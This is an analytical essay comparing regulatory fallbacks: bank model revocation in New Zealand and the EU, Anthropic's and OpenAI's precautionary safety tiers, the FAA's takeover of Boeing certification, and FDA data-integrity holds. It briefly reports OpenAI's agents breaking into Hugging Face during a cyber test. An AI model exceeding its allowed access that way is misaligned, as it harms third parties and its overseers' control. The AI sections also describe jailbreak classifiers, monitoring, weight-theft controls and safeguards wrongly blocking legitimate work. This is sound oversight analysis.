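New Zealand's regulator chose between repair and revocation case by case, whereas the EU has written a repair stage into law. Under *Article 146* (2013) of the Capital Requirements Regulation, a bank that models its credit risk must notify its supervisor if it no longer meets the conditions for doing so. It must then either present a plan for a timely return to compliance and carry it out within an agreed period, or show that the breach has no material effect. The article contains no fallback for a bank that does neither.

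Solvency II, the EU's directive for insurance companies, includes that last step. Under Article 118, an insurer whose internal model no longer meets the required standards must present a plan to restore compliance within a reasonable time, or show that the effect of non-compliance is immaterial. If the insurer fails to carry out the plan, the supervisor may require it to return to the standard formula, the insurance equivalent of the standardised approach.

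ANZ's credit models would probably have passed the immateriality test, given the 0.05% effect. The operational-risk breach would have been harder to excuse, since the bank had no approved model running to measure the difference against. Even so, under a rule like Article 118, ANZ could have offered to rebuild the model before being required to use the formula.

Giving a company time to repair a model avoids a sudden jump in its obligations, but its requirement still depends on the doubtful model in the meantime. The Reserve Bank addressed this at Westpac by adding capital during the repairs. Neither European article requires such an add-on, so the supervisor needs another legal basis to impose one.

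### Why the regulator revoked within weeks

The four New Zealand decisions came from one regulator in under three years.

| Bank and date | Failing | Response | Extra capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westpac, November 2017 | 17 of 35 models unapproved | add-on and 18 months to repair | about NZ$1 billion for two years |
| ANZ, May 2019 | approved operational-risk model unused since 2014 | revocation | NZ$277 million |
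| BNZ, November 2019 | three errors in capital calculations | higher minimum for the operational-risk model | NZ$250 million until repaired |
| ANZ, April 2020 | 17 of 33 wholesale credit models unapproved | supervised correction | none announced |

The ANZ revocation seems to have been narrow and inexpensive. The regulator could remove one accreditation, knew exactly how much capital the formula would require, and could see that the bank would cope. At Westpac, and later with ANZ's credit models, the fallback would have been expensive, and the regulator preferred to have the problems fixed. This fits the idea that regulators are more willing to use a fallback when it is affordable.

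The breach was unusually easy to prove. ANZ admitted it, so officials did not have to show that a model was statistically poor. The Reserve Bank's stated reason was "a persistent failure in its controls and attestation process", which concerns ANZ's honesty with its regulator more than the size of its risks. An AI developer could commit a similar breach by skipping a safety test it had promised in its own framework, and an official could establish that without judging how dangerous the model was.

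Ease of proof cannot fully explain the different outcomes, because Westpac did not dispute the findings against it and still kept its accreditation. The attestations may have made the difference, since Westpac had publicly disclosed its non-compliance since September 2016, while ANZ's directors kept attesting to compliance until the breach was discovered.

BNZ had a model to correct, while ANZ had dismantled its own years earlier and was using an old number scaled up for growth. Since ANZ had no approved model, the standardised approach was the obvious way to calculate its figure. The size of the increase alone does not explain the choice, because BNZ faced nearly the same increase and kept its model.

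The regulator also gave up little by revoking the accreditation. In the same announcement, it said it was proposing to move every bank to a new standardised approach for operational risk, partly because of "proven weaknesses" in internal modelling. If that happened, ANZ's competitors would lose the same permission, and ANZ would have nothing to win back. Deloitte's follow-up review found that ANZ had addressed the failings in its attestation process, but the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *ANZ NZ director attestation review finds marked improvement in governance* (2022) did not mention restoring the accreditation.

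The case is good evidence that a regulator can carry out a small revocation quickly, with no transition period, when a formula is ready and the company can afford the change. It is weaker evidence that affordability persuaded the regulator to act, because the missing model, the false attestations and the coming reform also gave it reasons to act.

Revoking permission quickly may also discourage banks from reporting their own errors. ANZ had reported the breach itself, and revocation followed within six weeks. In 2018 the bank had disclosed a different capital error, in its treatment of loan facilities for large companies, and the regulator took no enforcement action, partly because ANZ had raised the issue. The threat of prosecution over false statements still gives banks a reason to disclose, and a modest fallback at least keeps the penalty for doing so small.

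## AI company frameworks that assume the worse case

AI regulators have no formula like the one that replaced ANZ's model, but some AI companies already apply a conservative default tier to their own models. When a company cannot rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold, it applies the safeguards meant for models that have. This lets the company act without knowing exactly how dangerous the model is. But the company imposes the tier on itself and can rewrite it at any time.

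Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI.

### Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Until May 2025, all of the company's models ran under ASL-2, which included training them to refuse dangerous requests about weapons. ASL-3 was required once a model could significantly help people with a basic science or engineering background obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

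The policy also covered doubtful cases by requiring Anthropic to apply the higher level of safeguards to any model that it had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below the threshold.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below the threshold to stay at ASL-2. Its successor, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers reported that it performed unlike any model they had tried. Anthropic said in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3, so it applied the safeguards while it continued testing. It also wanted practice in running them before they became necessary. The doubt did not extend to Claude Sonnet 4, which did not come near the threshold.

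The main addition was a set of classifiers, separate language models that read users' requests and the model's answers and block a narrow range of harmful material in real time. Anthropic described prohibited, borderline and clearly permitted uses, then trained the classifiers to distinguish them using artificial examples of each. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Anthropic focused on universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that reliably get around a model's restrictions, because building a weapon takes long and repeated help and a single leaked fact matters much less.

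Slower monitoring systems looked for harmful conversations that the classifiers had missed, and Anthropic paid outsiders to report jailbreaks. Organisations doing legitimate research could apply to be vetted and exempted from some of the blocking.

ASL-3 also covered theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's filters. Anthropic used more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. Another control limited how fast data could leave the servers that held them, because the weights are so large that a slow connection gives the company time to notice a theft.

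The obligations increased modestly. Customers kept access to the model, though the classifiers needed some extra computing power and wrongly blocked some legitimate requests. Anthropic (2026) later described the cost to the company as reasonable.

Anthropic could also remove the safeguards if it found that Opus 4 was below the threshold, but the evidence for that became harder to get. By February 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that their risk was low. Those tests didn't prove that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results remained ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. ASL-3 has since become a standing commitment for models at this threshold.

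### OpenAI's precautionary "High" ratings

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two risk levels. A model rated High significantly increases an existing danger and needs safeguards before release. A model rated Critical could create a new kind of danger and needs safeguards during development as well. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the evidence and recommends what to do, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

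In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks with software tools, and rated it High for biological and chemical risks as a precaution. The threshold for that rating was that a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent met it. According to Fortune (2025), the safeguards included refusing requests that might be meant to help make a weapon and flagging suspicious requests for expert review. OpenAI gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same precautionary rating.

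In February 2026, OpenAI gave its first High rating for cybersecurity to GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It again lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold but could not rule it out. OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords, and used automated monitors to look for signs of attacks. These measures could also affect programmers doing legitimate security work. OpenAI said security researchers who wanted a more permissive model could apply to an invitation-only programme.

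OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, left out the uncertainty when he announced the rating, calling GPT-5.3-Codex the company's first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). A regulator using such ratings would have to record whether a developer had measured an ability or only failed to rule it out, because only the second kind of rating should change if better tests show that the model lacks the ability.

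Outsiders also cannot easily check whether the safeguards meet the higher standard. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critic's review of the product's July 2025 launch, called OpenAI's standard for High security weak and vague, and said outsiders would find it almost impossible to disprove a claim to have met it.

### The Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI first applied this caution to its top level, Critical, in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August), it said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached that level for cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent.

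Twenty-five days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating. In tests led by experts, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. If OpenAI had waited for this evidence before tightening its controls, it would have spent those weeks developing a Critical model under the old ones.

The April 2025 framework was much stricter on paper. It required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until the company had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it first. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised a revision. The company was by then rewriting the document, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI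 to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI only partly halted its work. It paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, and continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls. It did this partly because of the Critical threshold and partly because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a separate cybersecurity test. OpenAI wrote the new controls and judged them sufficient itself, though it could argue that they were the safeguards the framework required. It released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after it first raised the possibility of a Critical rating.

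The safeguards used more resources than the earlier ones. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covered. At release, the company limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

Everyone else received a more restricted model. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that used jailbreaks to seek prohibited cyber help, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards had to catch the remaining 8.5%. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards could also interrupt legitimate work unrelated to cybersecurity, and that a flagged task would stop altogether for customers who used Astra through their own software.

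### Turning the practice into a regulator's default

A regulator could apply the same presumption to a developer that it no longer trusts. Suppose a law let approved developers use their own tests to show that a model was below a threshold. If the regulator revoked that permission, the developer's test results would no longer count. The regulator would presume that the model was over the threshold, and the developer would have to apply the higher-level safeguards until an outside assessor showed otherwise. No AI law appears to contain this rule.

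Under a presumption of the higher tier, the regulator would need only a reason to distrust the tests, not proof that the model was dangerous or an estimate of how dangerous it was. Such reasons can be mundane. In an October 2024 entry in its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, such as sampling many answers and keeping the best, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. In a case like this, the regulator could require stronger safeguards while someone else repeated the tests.

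This fallback could also cover models already in use. Classifiers run alongside a model, so a developer can add them without withdrawing the model from customers, unless it has published the weights. But a developer without classifiers would need time to build them, so the regulator would again have to choose between a transition period and a suspension.

Showing that a model is below the threshold may be the hardest part. An outside assessor would have the same inconclusive biology tests as Anthropic. For the most capable models, the presumption could become permanent because nobody could provide the evidence needed to end it.

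In biology, the fallback might also have little effect on Anthropic or OpenAI, since both already apply their higher-level safeguards to their strongest models. Revocation would mostly affect developers with weaker protections. For it to affect Anthropic and OpenAI, a regulator would have to require something extra, such as an outside test of whether the safeguards work.

### Who sets the threshold

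A developer that sets its own threshold can avoid the default by moving the threshold. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. The earlier text had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

Anthropic made a larger change to its policy in February 2026. The policy then had a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. On 10 February, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later, it published a new version of the policy that removed the threshold and kept a higher one, for AI that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

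The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic was avoiding its own rule. It had already promised to publish reports on the risk of sabotage by its most capable models, partly because it didn't want to rely only on subjective judgements. Still, a bank whose trading desk has had 11 exceptions cannot raise the limit of 12. A regulator's presumption would need the same protection, so a public body would have to set both the threshold and the tests.

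Anthropic accepts part of this argument. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate.

### Frameworks that do not match

A regulator could avoid writing thresholds by holding each developer to its own framework, but the obligations would then vary widely.

| Ability of the model | OpenAI's framework of April 2025 | Anthropic's 2026 policy |
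|---|---|---|
| Helping a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon | High: safeguards against misuse and theft | maintain ASL-3 protections |
| Helping experts make a new kind of biological or chemical weapon | Critical: halt development until adequate safeguards are specified | extend ASL-3-strength protections to more uses |
| Carrying out cyberattacks | High and Critical levels, with a halt at Critical | no threshold in version 3.0 |
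| Automating AI research | High: stronger security; Critical: halt as above | security research, logging of AI development, alignment tests, external review |

The two companies roughly agree on the first row and differ on the rest. Anthropic's earlier policy listed cyber operations only as an ability under assessment, and version 3.0 removed the reference without explanation. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may no longer expect cyber operations to cause a catastrophe.

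If a company that lost permission to assess its own risks had to follow the higher tier of its own framework, OpenAI would have to halt over capabilities that would require Anthropic to add only a few more filters. Companies would then have a reason to write lenient frameworks before any regulator could use them.

### When the higher level is a halt

A common threshold would not be enough if nobody knew what safeguards to require above it. Anthropic defined ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined, and OpenAI's framework had the same gap at its Critical level. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND found that protecting weights from the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

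When there are no safeguards to apply, the default is to halt development. Suppose a regulator revoked a developer's permission to assess its own risks when its model was already rated High. Presuming the model to be one level higher would make it Critical, and under OpenAI's framework development would have to stop. The developer would go from running extra filters to stopping work because its tests were unreliable, even if nothing suggested that the model was Critical. Officials would probably hesitate to cause such a large jump in obligations.

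Anthropic's handling of Opus 4 suggests a limit to assuming the worse case. When the company applied ASL-3 as a precaution, its policy required it to rule out the need for ASL-4, so the assumption moved the model up by only one level. A regulator could assume that a model needs each level of protection that has workable safeguards, but require some positive evidence before imposing a halt. An outside assessor would have to check the top level quickly, because the regulator could no longer rely on the developer to rule it out.

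### The pause pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic once set itself a much harsher fallback. Its first policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, said the safety levels implicitly required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

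The original version of the pledge let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency involving a reckless competitor. A later version broadened this exception to cases where another developer had crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, removed the pledge. Anthropic argued that if it paused while competitors continued, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast the field moved, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but its test results were too ambiguous to make a strong public case. It also said the political climate favoured competitiveness over safety. Firstpost reported that the company, in a statement to Business Insider, cited "heightened competition" and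 the lack of effective regulation.

Another of Anthropic's reasons applies to any harsh fallback. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause, so a pledge meant to make the company cautious also gave it an incentive not to make that declaration.

Williams and Freund argue that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They think a real pause would have shown governments that the danger was serious, whereas a report that admits a high risk and justifies release anyway would draw much less attention. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own promises.

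Their overall view is more favourable, partly because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They prefer an open change of policy to a promise the company would not keep or an exception it would have to justify by playing down the risk. However, Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now regard all AI companies' safety promises as worthless.

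The pledge was never really tested. Anthropic said the situation it feared, in which one developer paused while less careful rivals moved ahead, had not yet arisen. The episode therefore shows that the company expected the downsides of a pause to be too great, but not what the effects would have been.

A government can order a hold whether or not the company is willing to stop, as with the June 2026 suspension of two Anthropic models. A law could also bind every developer in a country, which would partly answer the objection about competitors, although foreign rivals could continue. If the law presumed the higher tier whenever the evidence was inadequate, a developer would gain nothing by refusing to declare that it had crossed a threshold.

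### Where the frameworks stand now

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, but describes its other safety goals as public targets rather than hard commitments. The company may still choose to pause development.

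The policy also requires Anthropic to publish Risk Reports, which set out the overall danger from its models and its reasons for proceeding. Version 3.0 required outside review only if a model was highly capable and the company had significantly redacted its report. In April 2026 Anthropic authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

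OpenAI was still using its April 2025 thresholds when it released Astra, although it had promised a revised framework. The April 2025 framework also lets the company adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change and keep its protections stronger than the competitor's. As with Astra's rating, OpenAI's leadership would make the decision, with oversight from a board committee.

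## Boeing, whose aircraft the regulator certified itself from 2019 to 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each decide for themselves when to tighten their safeguards, but in aviation a public authority has made that decision for a company and then done the company's checking itself. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) normally lets Boeing employees issue the certificate that each new aircraft needs before delivery. It took that task back for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. As the fallback, FAA staff did the same check against the same standard. From 29 September 2025 Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternating weeks, and Boeing regained the whole task on 20 July 2026.

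### How Boeing employees sign for the government

Since 2009 the FAA has run the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, which lets a company's employees carry out certification work on the agency's behalf. One aim was to ease the FAA's workload, according to *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), an audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general. Boeing's ODA unit inspects aircraft, issues certificates and makes engineering decisions about parts that do not match the approved design. The unit's members are Boeing employees but act as the FAA's representatives, so FAA policy requires Boeing to give them enough time and authority to work without pressure from the rest of the company.

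The certificate at issue is the *airworthiness certificate*, which confirms that one finished aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to fly. A *type certificate* approves the design itself, and a *production certificate* shows that the manufacturer can build it repeatedly, according to *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* on the aviation blog View from the Wing.

Investigators blamed the two 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, on a new software system that Boeing had developed for the aircraft. In 2019 the FAA took back the final inspection, which checks that an aircraft matches its approved design. Because the fault was in the design itself, a MAX built exactly as specified would have passed with the dangerous software on board, whoever inspected it.

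### Why the FAA stepped in

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, but Boeing kept building it at a slower rate, and by late November more than 300 finished jets were in storage. On 26 November, the FAA wrote to Boeing that it had not considered such a backlog when it gave Boeing employees the power to certify aircraft (Fortune, 2019). The FAA said it would issue the certificates itself until it was confident that Boeing had working quality controls, stable delivery processes and production that met every regulatory standard (AIN, 2019).

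The FAA's decision on 15 February 2022 to inspect every 787 itself followed manufacturing defects. Workers must fill any gap wider than five thousandths of an inch where two sections of the fuselage meet. Boeing had found gaps that broke this rule, and it suspended deliveries in May 2021 after the FAA raised concerns about its proposed inspection method, according to Shepardson and Johnson (2022). The FAA said its own inspections would let it confirm whether Boeing's fixes to the manufacturing process had worked, according to AviationPros' *When Boeing 787 Deliveries Resume, FAA Will Certify Each Plane Itself* (2022).

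Boeing was not delivering the aircraft concerned when either withdrawal took effect. The FAA began inspecting the MAX about a year after its letter, so it had time to find and schedule inspectors. If Boeing had been delivering the aircraft every day, the agency would have had to staff the work immediately or stop deliveries.

### The grounding, the certificates and the production cap

News reports often conflate several FAA measures. Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026), for instance, describes Boeing's loss of certificate authority as part of the crackdown after a 2024 accident, although the FAA had withdrawn that authority years earlier.

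| Measure | What it covered | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding of the 737 MAX | flights by every MAX | 13 March 2019 | 18 November 2020 |
| FAA issues MAX certificates | each MAX built since the grounding | 26 November 2019 | partly 29 September 2025, fully 20 July 2026 |
| FAA issues 787 certificates | each new 787 | 15 February 2022 | same dates as the MAX |
| Limit on 737 MAX production | aircraft built per month | January 2024, at 38 | still 47 a month in July 2026 |

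The FAA approved the MAX's design changes in a separate decision. Even after it lifted the grounding, it had to approve each US airline's revised pilot training, and it continued to issue the certificates for new aircraft itself, according to FAA updates from the time.

Revoking Boeing's permission to certify its own aircraft affected only new ones. Boeing had delivered nearly 400 MAX jets before the grounding, and the Associated Press reported that the 2019 decision did not cover aircraft already approved. For 787s already in service, the FAA ordered inspections of particular aircraft where it suspected assembly faults.

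Boeing also kept most of its delegation. Its ODA unit retained its other functions, and in May 2025 the FAA renewed the whole authorisation for three years. The FAA's withdrawal was as narrow as the Reserve Bank's withdrawal of one of ANZ's models, partly because the FAA could take over a final inspection far more easily than Boeing's engineering. View from the Wing estimates that the FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers and Boeing has 40,000 to 45,000 engineers. The Boeing figure must cover the entire company, because the Congressional Research Service (2024) counts about 48,000 employees of every kind in its airliner business.

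### What the inspections took in staff and time

Each nose-to-tail inspection took roughly eight hours, The Air Current reported when MAX deliveries resumed. Boeing could not deliver an aircraft until an FAA inspector had checked it, so deliveries depended on inspectors' availability as well as on Boeing's production. The agency said in 2019 that it had enough inspectors to meet Boeing's planned schedule, according to Leeham News' *FAA assumes MAX inspections, won’t slow deliveries, agency says* (2019), and the evidence mostly supports this. Deliveries fell by about 20% in 2024, but the Congressional Research Service attributes that to the production limits and a two-month strike.

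A rough calculation suggests that the final check takes little staff time. The FAA had done more than 900 inspections by August 2023. If each took one person eight hours, the total would be about 7,200 hours over 32 months, or less than two full-time jobs. With three people per inspection, the work would take about four or five full-time staff. This leaves out travel, paperwork and repeat visits after repairs, and there appears to be no public estimate of what the inspections cost. They probably cost Boeing much less than the defects did. The inspector general put the losses from reworking faulty 787 parts at more than $5.8 billion.

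Overseeing the factory takes many more people. After the 2024 accident, about 35 FAA staff spent six weeks auditing Boeing and its supplier Spirit AeroSystems, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *New Details of Boeing’s Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024). At 40 hours a week, that is 8,400 hours, more than the estimate above for two and a half years of final checks. The FAA listed 97 alleged breaches of its requirements by Boeing and 21 by Spirit. It also stationed more inspectors at both companies. FAA Administrator Mike Whitaker told senators that he had started with 24, now had a number in the low 30s and was aiming for 55, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Presses FAA on Plans to Strengthen Aviation Manufacturing Oversight*.

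The FAA has to find these people in a workforce that also oversees airlines. In March 2026 the deputy inspector general testified that staff shortages made it hard for the agency to complete all its required inspections, according to Bloomberg Government's *FAA Inspector Shortage Threatens Air Safety, Watchdog Warns* (2026). The office that supervises United Airlines had a third of its posts vacant and only four inspectors for the airline's 521 Boeing 737s, Shepardson reported for Reuters in February. Neither finding is about Boeing's factories, but inspectors checking new 737s can't do other work at the same time.

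A bank that returns to the standard formula pays for the extra capital itself, but when a regulator takes over a company's inspections, much of the burden falls on the regulator's own staff. This gives the regulator a reason to hand the work back, perhaps before the company has earned it.

### The attempt to return the authority in 2023

FAA officials began the process of returning the authority in August 2023. The official who drafted the request said that the quality of Boeing's aircraft had improved steadily. But when the inspector general's auditors fitted a trend line to that official's data, the average number of problems identified on each 737 had risen by 0.091 a month, or nearly three in total between December 2020 and July 2023. The FAA had results from only three inspections of the 787.

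When the auditors asked the FAA for the criteria that Boeing had to meet, the agency said that criteria existed but could not produce any. Its 2019 letter had listed broad conditions, such as functional quality control, but gave no way to measure them. A bank's trading desk, by contrast, knows the exact scores it needs to regain its permission.

The managers who supported the return also did not know that other FAA staff were investigating claims that Boeing had put undue pressure on its ODA inspectors. The pressure was most likely at the final inspection before delivery. Under the old arrangement, Boeing could present an aircraft to its own inspectors at any time, whereas the FAA made the company book ahead. This booking rule was probably the most useful part of the fallback, and the FAA could also have imposed it on Boeing's inspectors.

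Senior officials had not yet approved the request when, on 5 January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries. Workers at Boeing's Renton factory had opened the plug to reach damaged rivets and closed it without the bolts that held it in place. The NTSB, the federal accident investigator, found in *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to train, guide and supervise workers in its procedure for removing parts. It named the FAA's ineffective surveillance and audit planning as a contributing factor.

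Boeing delivered that aircraft at the end of October 2023, when only FAA staff could issue a MAX certificate. The agency's inspectors did not catch the missing bolts in their final check. Final assembly of a 737 involves more than 2,400 processes, so an inspector with eight hours would have about 12 seconds for each. The check takes place after assembly and relies on records of earlier work. Boeing's removal procedure was supposed to create such a record and ensure that workers put the bolts back.

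Earlier checks can show much more. Boeing requires a *first article inspection*, which tests whether a new production process makes parts that match the design. Only one of the seven main sections of the 787's fuselage had completed this inspection, and it was the only section without reported manufacturing errors. The FAA manager overseeing the 787 did not know that the other six had not completed it. In the three years to September 2023, Boeing itself disclosed about 63% of the nearly 1,100 cases of non-compliance that the FAA recorded. Even while it signed every certificate, the FAA depended on Boeing to find and report most faults.

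### Alternating weeks

After the accident, the FAA agreed with the inspector general to set specific, measurable criteria for returning any certification authority to Boeing, with a target date of 30 September 2025. On 26 September 2025, it announced that Boeing would resume issuing some certificates on 29 September. The FAA (2025) cited a thorough review of Boeing's production quality but named no criteria. It said the change would free inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly.

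Boeing's ODA unit and the FAA then issued the certificates for both models in alternating weeks. In July 2026 the FAA (2026) reported that over eight months the two had produced "comparable production quality findings", and it gave the whole task back to Boeing. Boeing had been without this authority for more than six and a half years on the MAX and nearly four and a half on the 787.

Having Boeing and the FAA take turns inspecting aircraft was a sensible way to test Boeing's inspectors. Both teams saw aircraft from the same factories in the same months, so a general change in quality would have affected both. If Boeing's staff had been approving aircraft too easily, they should have recorded fewer problems than the FAA's inspectors. They did not, which is fair evidence that the FAA could return the final check to Boeing without losing much.

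The evidence has limits. The announcement contains no figures, so outsiders cannot see how many problems each team found or how large a gap the FAA would have accepted. Boeing's inspectors knew that the agency was comparing them with its own. Two teams can also agree because both miss the same things, as the door plug suggests they might. The sample was modest too, since Boeing's limit never exceeded 47 MAX jets a month in that period and each team therefore inspected about 190 at most. A team that missed nothing serious in 190 aircraft could still have a true rate of serious misses as high as one in 60.

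View from the Wing goes further, arguing from the result that direct FAA inspection adds no safety value. That may be true of the final check in 2026, but the comparison cannot show that the FAA was wrong to step in seven years earlier. Nobody compared the two teams in 2019, when the MAX was grounded and hundreds of finished jets sat in storage. By 2025 the FAA had put more inspectors in the factories, limited production and made Boeing write a plan to fix its quality system. Boeing's inspectors may have matched the FAA's partly because of those changes.

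Workers were still under pressure when those changes began. In a May 2024 survey of about 2,100 manufacturing staff, only 47% answered favourably when Boeing asked whether their teams kept up their standards under schedule pressure. Boeing was then building far fewer aircraft than in 2018, when it made 52 a month. It now plans to reach 52 again, and Airways expects the return of the certificates to ease deliveries. The factory inspectors will have to notice if quality slips as output rises.

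### Could a government AI institute do the same?

If an AI developer lost permission to assess its own models and a government institute of AI specialists had to test them instead, the institute's job would in one respect be lighter than the FAA's. Aircraft differ from one another because workers build each one by hand, but every copy of a model is identical, so the institute would have to test each new version only once. A developer might release only a handful of major versions in a year.

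The FAA's inspectors could compare each aircraft with an approved design, but an AI model has no equivalent. The closest substitute would be a list of tests that the regulator had approved in advance. The institute could rerun those tests on the finished model and check the developer's results, which would expose skipped tests, misreported scores and the kind of weak testing methods that Anthropic admitted to in 2024. Rerunning the tests would not show whether the list covered the right dangers. Judging that is closer to approving a design, and the FAA never tried to replace Boeing's engineers in that work.

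Problems that arise during training may also be hard to find in the finished model, much as missing bolts were hard to find in a finished aircraft. The institute would need people inside the company during training to catch them. The FAA's target of 55 inspectors at Boeing and Spirit is a rough guide to how many, although an AI company has fewer physical processes to watch and the staff would need rarer skills. The audits of the FAA also show that having enough inspectors is not sufficient, because its inspectors often chose to examine processes they already knew, usually worked only the weekday first shift, and gave Boeing one to two weeks' notice of routine audits.

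A well-funded institute could probably repeat a fixed set of tests and keep a resident team on site for one developer, but it would have to hire and train the staff before revoking the developer's permission to assess its own risks. The FAA had about a year between taking back the authority to issue MAX certificates and issuing the first one, because the aircraft could not fly in the meantime. An AI model already on the market would stay in use during such a delay. An institute that started without enough staff would have to move people from its work on other developers or rely on private assessors.

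## Drug makers whose test data the US regulator stops trusting

When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stops trusting a drug company's data, the company has to pay outside experts for an audit. The FDA decides whether to approve a drug mainly from the company's own test results, so false results undermine the decision. Under its Application Integrity Policy, the agency stops reviewing the company's pending applications until it has checked the finished audit. Drugs already on sale usually stay on sale.

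The policy came out of a scandal among makers of generic drugs, the cheaper copies of brand-name medicines. A House subcommittee began investigating the industry in July 1988. The subcommittee and the FDA found that four FDA employees had accepted illegal gratuities from generic drug companies and that eleven companies had falsified data, according to FDA's *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities* (1991). When the agency found fraud or discrepancies in a company's applications, it usually later found more in others from the same company. It concluded that checking only the applications with proven fraud would not be enough.

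### From the finding to the final inspection

To start the process, the FDA needs evidence of a "pattern or practice" of misconduct serious enough to cast doubt on a company's data, but it does not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive. The FDA's *Application Integrity Policy*, a set of staff procedures from March 1998, defines a pattern as more than one instance and includes repeated errors caused by incompetence or negligence. If only one application is in doubt, reviewers normally handle it in the ordinary way, unless the cause is a company-wide problem such as badly trained staff.

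The agency then stops the scientific review of every affected application, which can mean one product, everything from one factory, or everything the company has submitted. It doesn't have to hold a hearing first, because it treats the pause as a decision about its own work, not a penalty. One critic of the draft policy argued that this amounted to banning companies without legal authority. The FDA replied that it could still approve the applications later, and that Congress had not given it the power to ban anyone. A pause that lasts for years may still affect a company much as a ban would.

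The company must next carry out what the policy calls a credible internal review, which should involve outside consultants who had no part in the wrongdoing. The consultants send their reports to the FDA and the company at the same time. One commenter on the draft warned that a consultant had already missed false statements in an earlier case. The agency answered that it would always investigate further before accepting a consultant's findings.

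The company also writes a corrective action plan, signed by its chief executive or another senior official, and removes anyone involved in the wrongdoing from authority over matters the FDA regulates. If an application contains fraudulent data, the company normally has to submit a new application rather than just replace the bad figures. The new application must identify the false parts of the old one, and a senior executive must certify that the new data are true.

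Finally, the FDA inspects the company to check that the review and the plan have worked. It declined to set a timetable for these inspections. It lifts the hold for all affected applications at once, so one badly documented product can delay the others.

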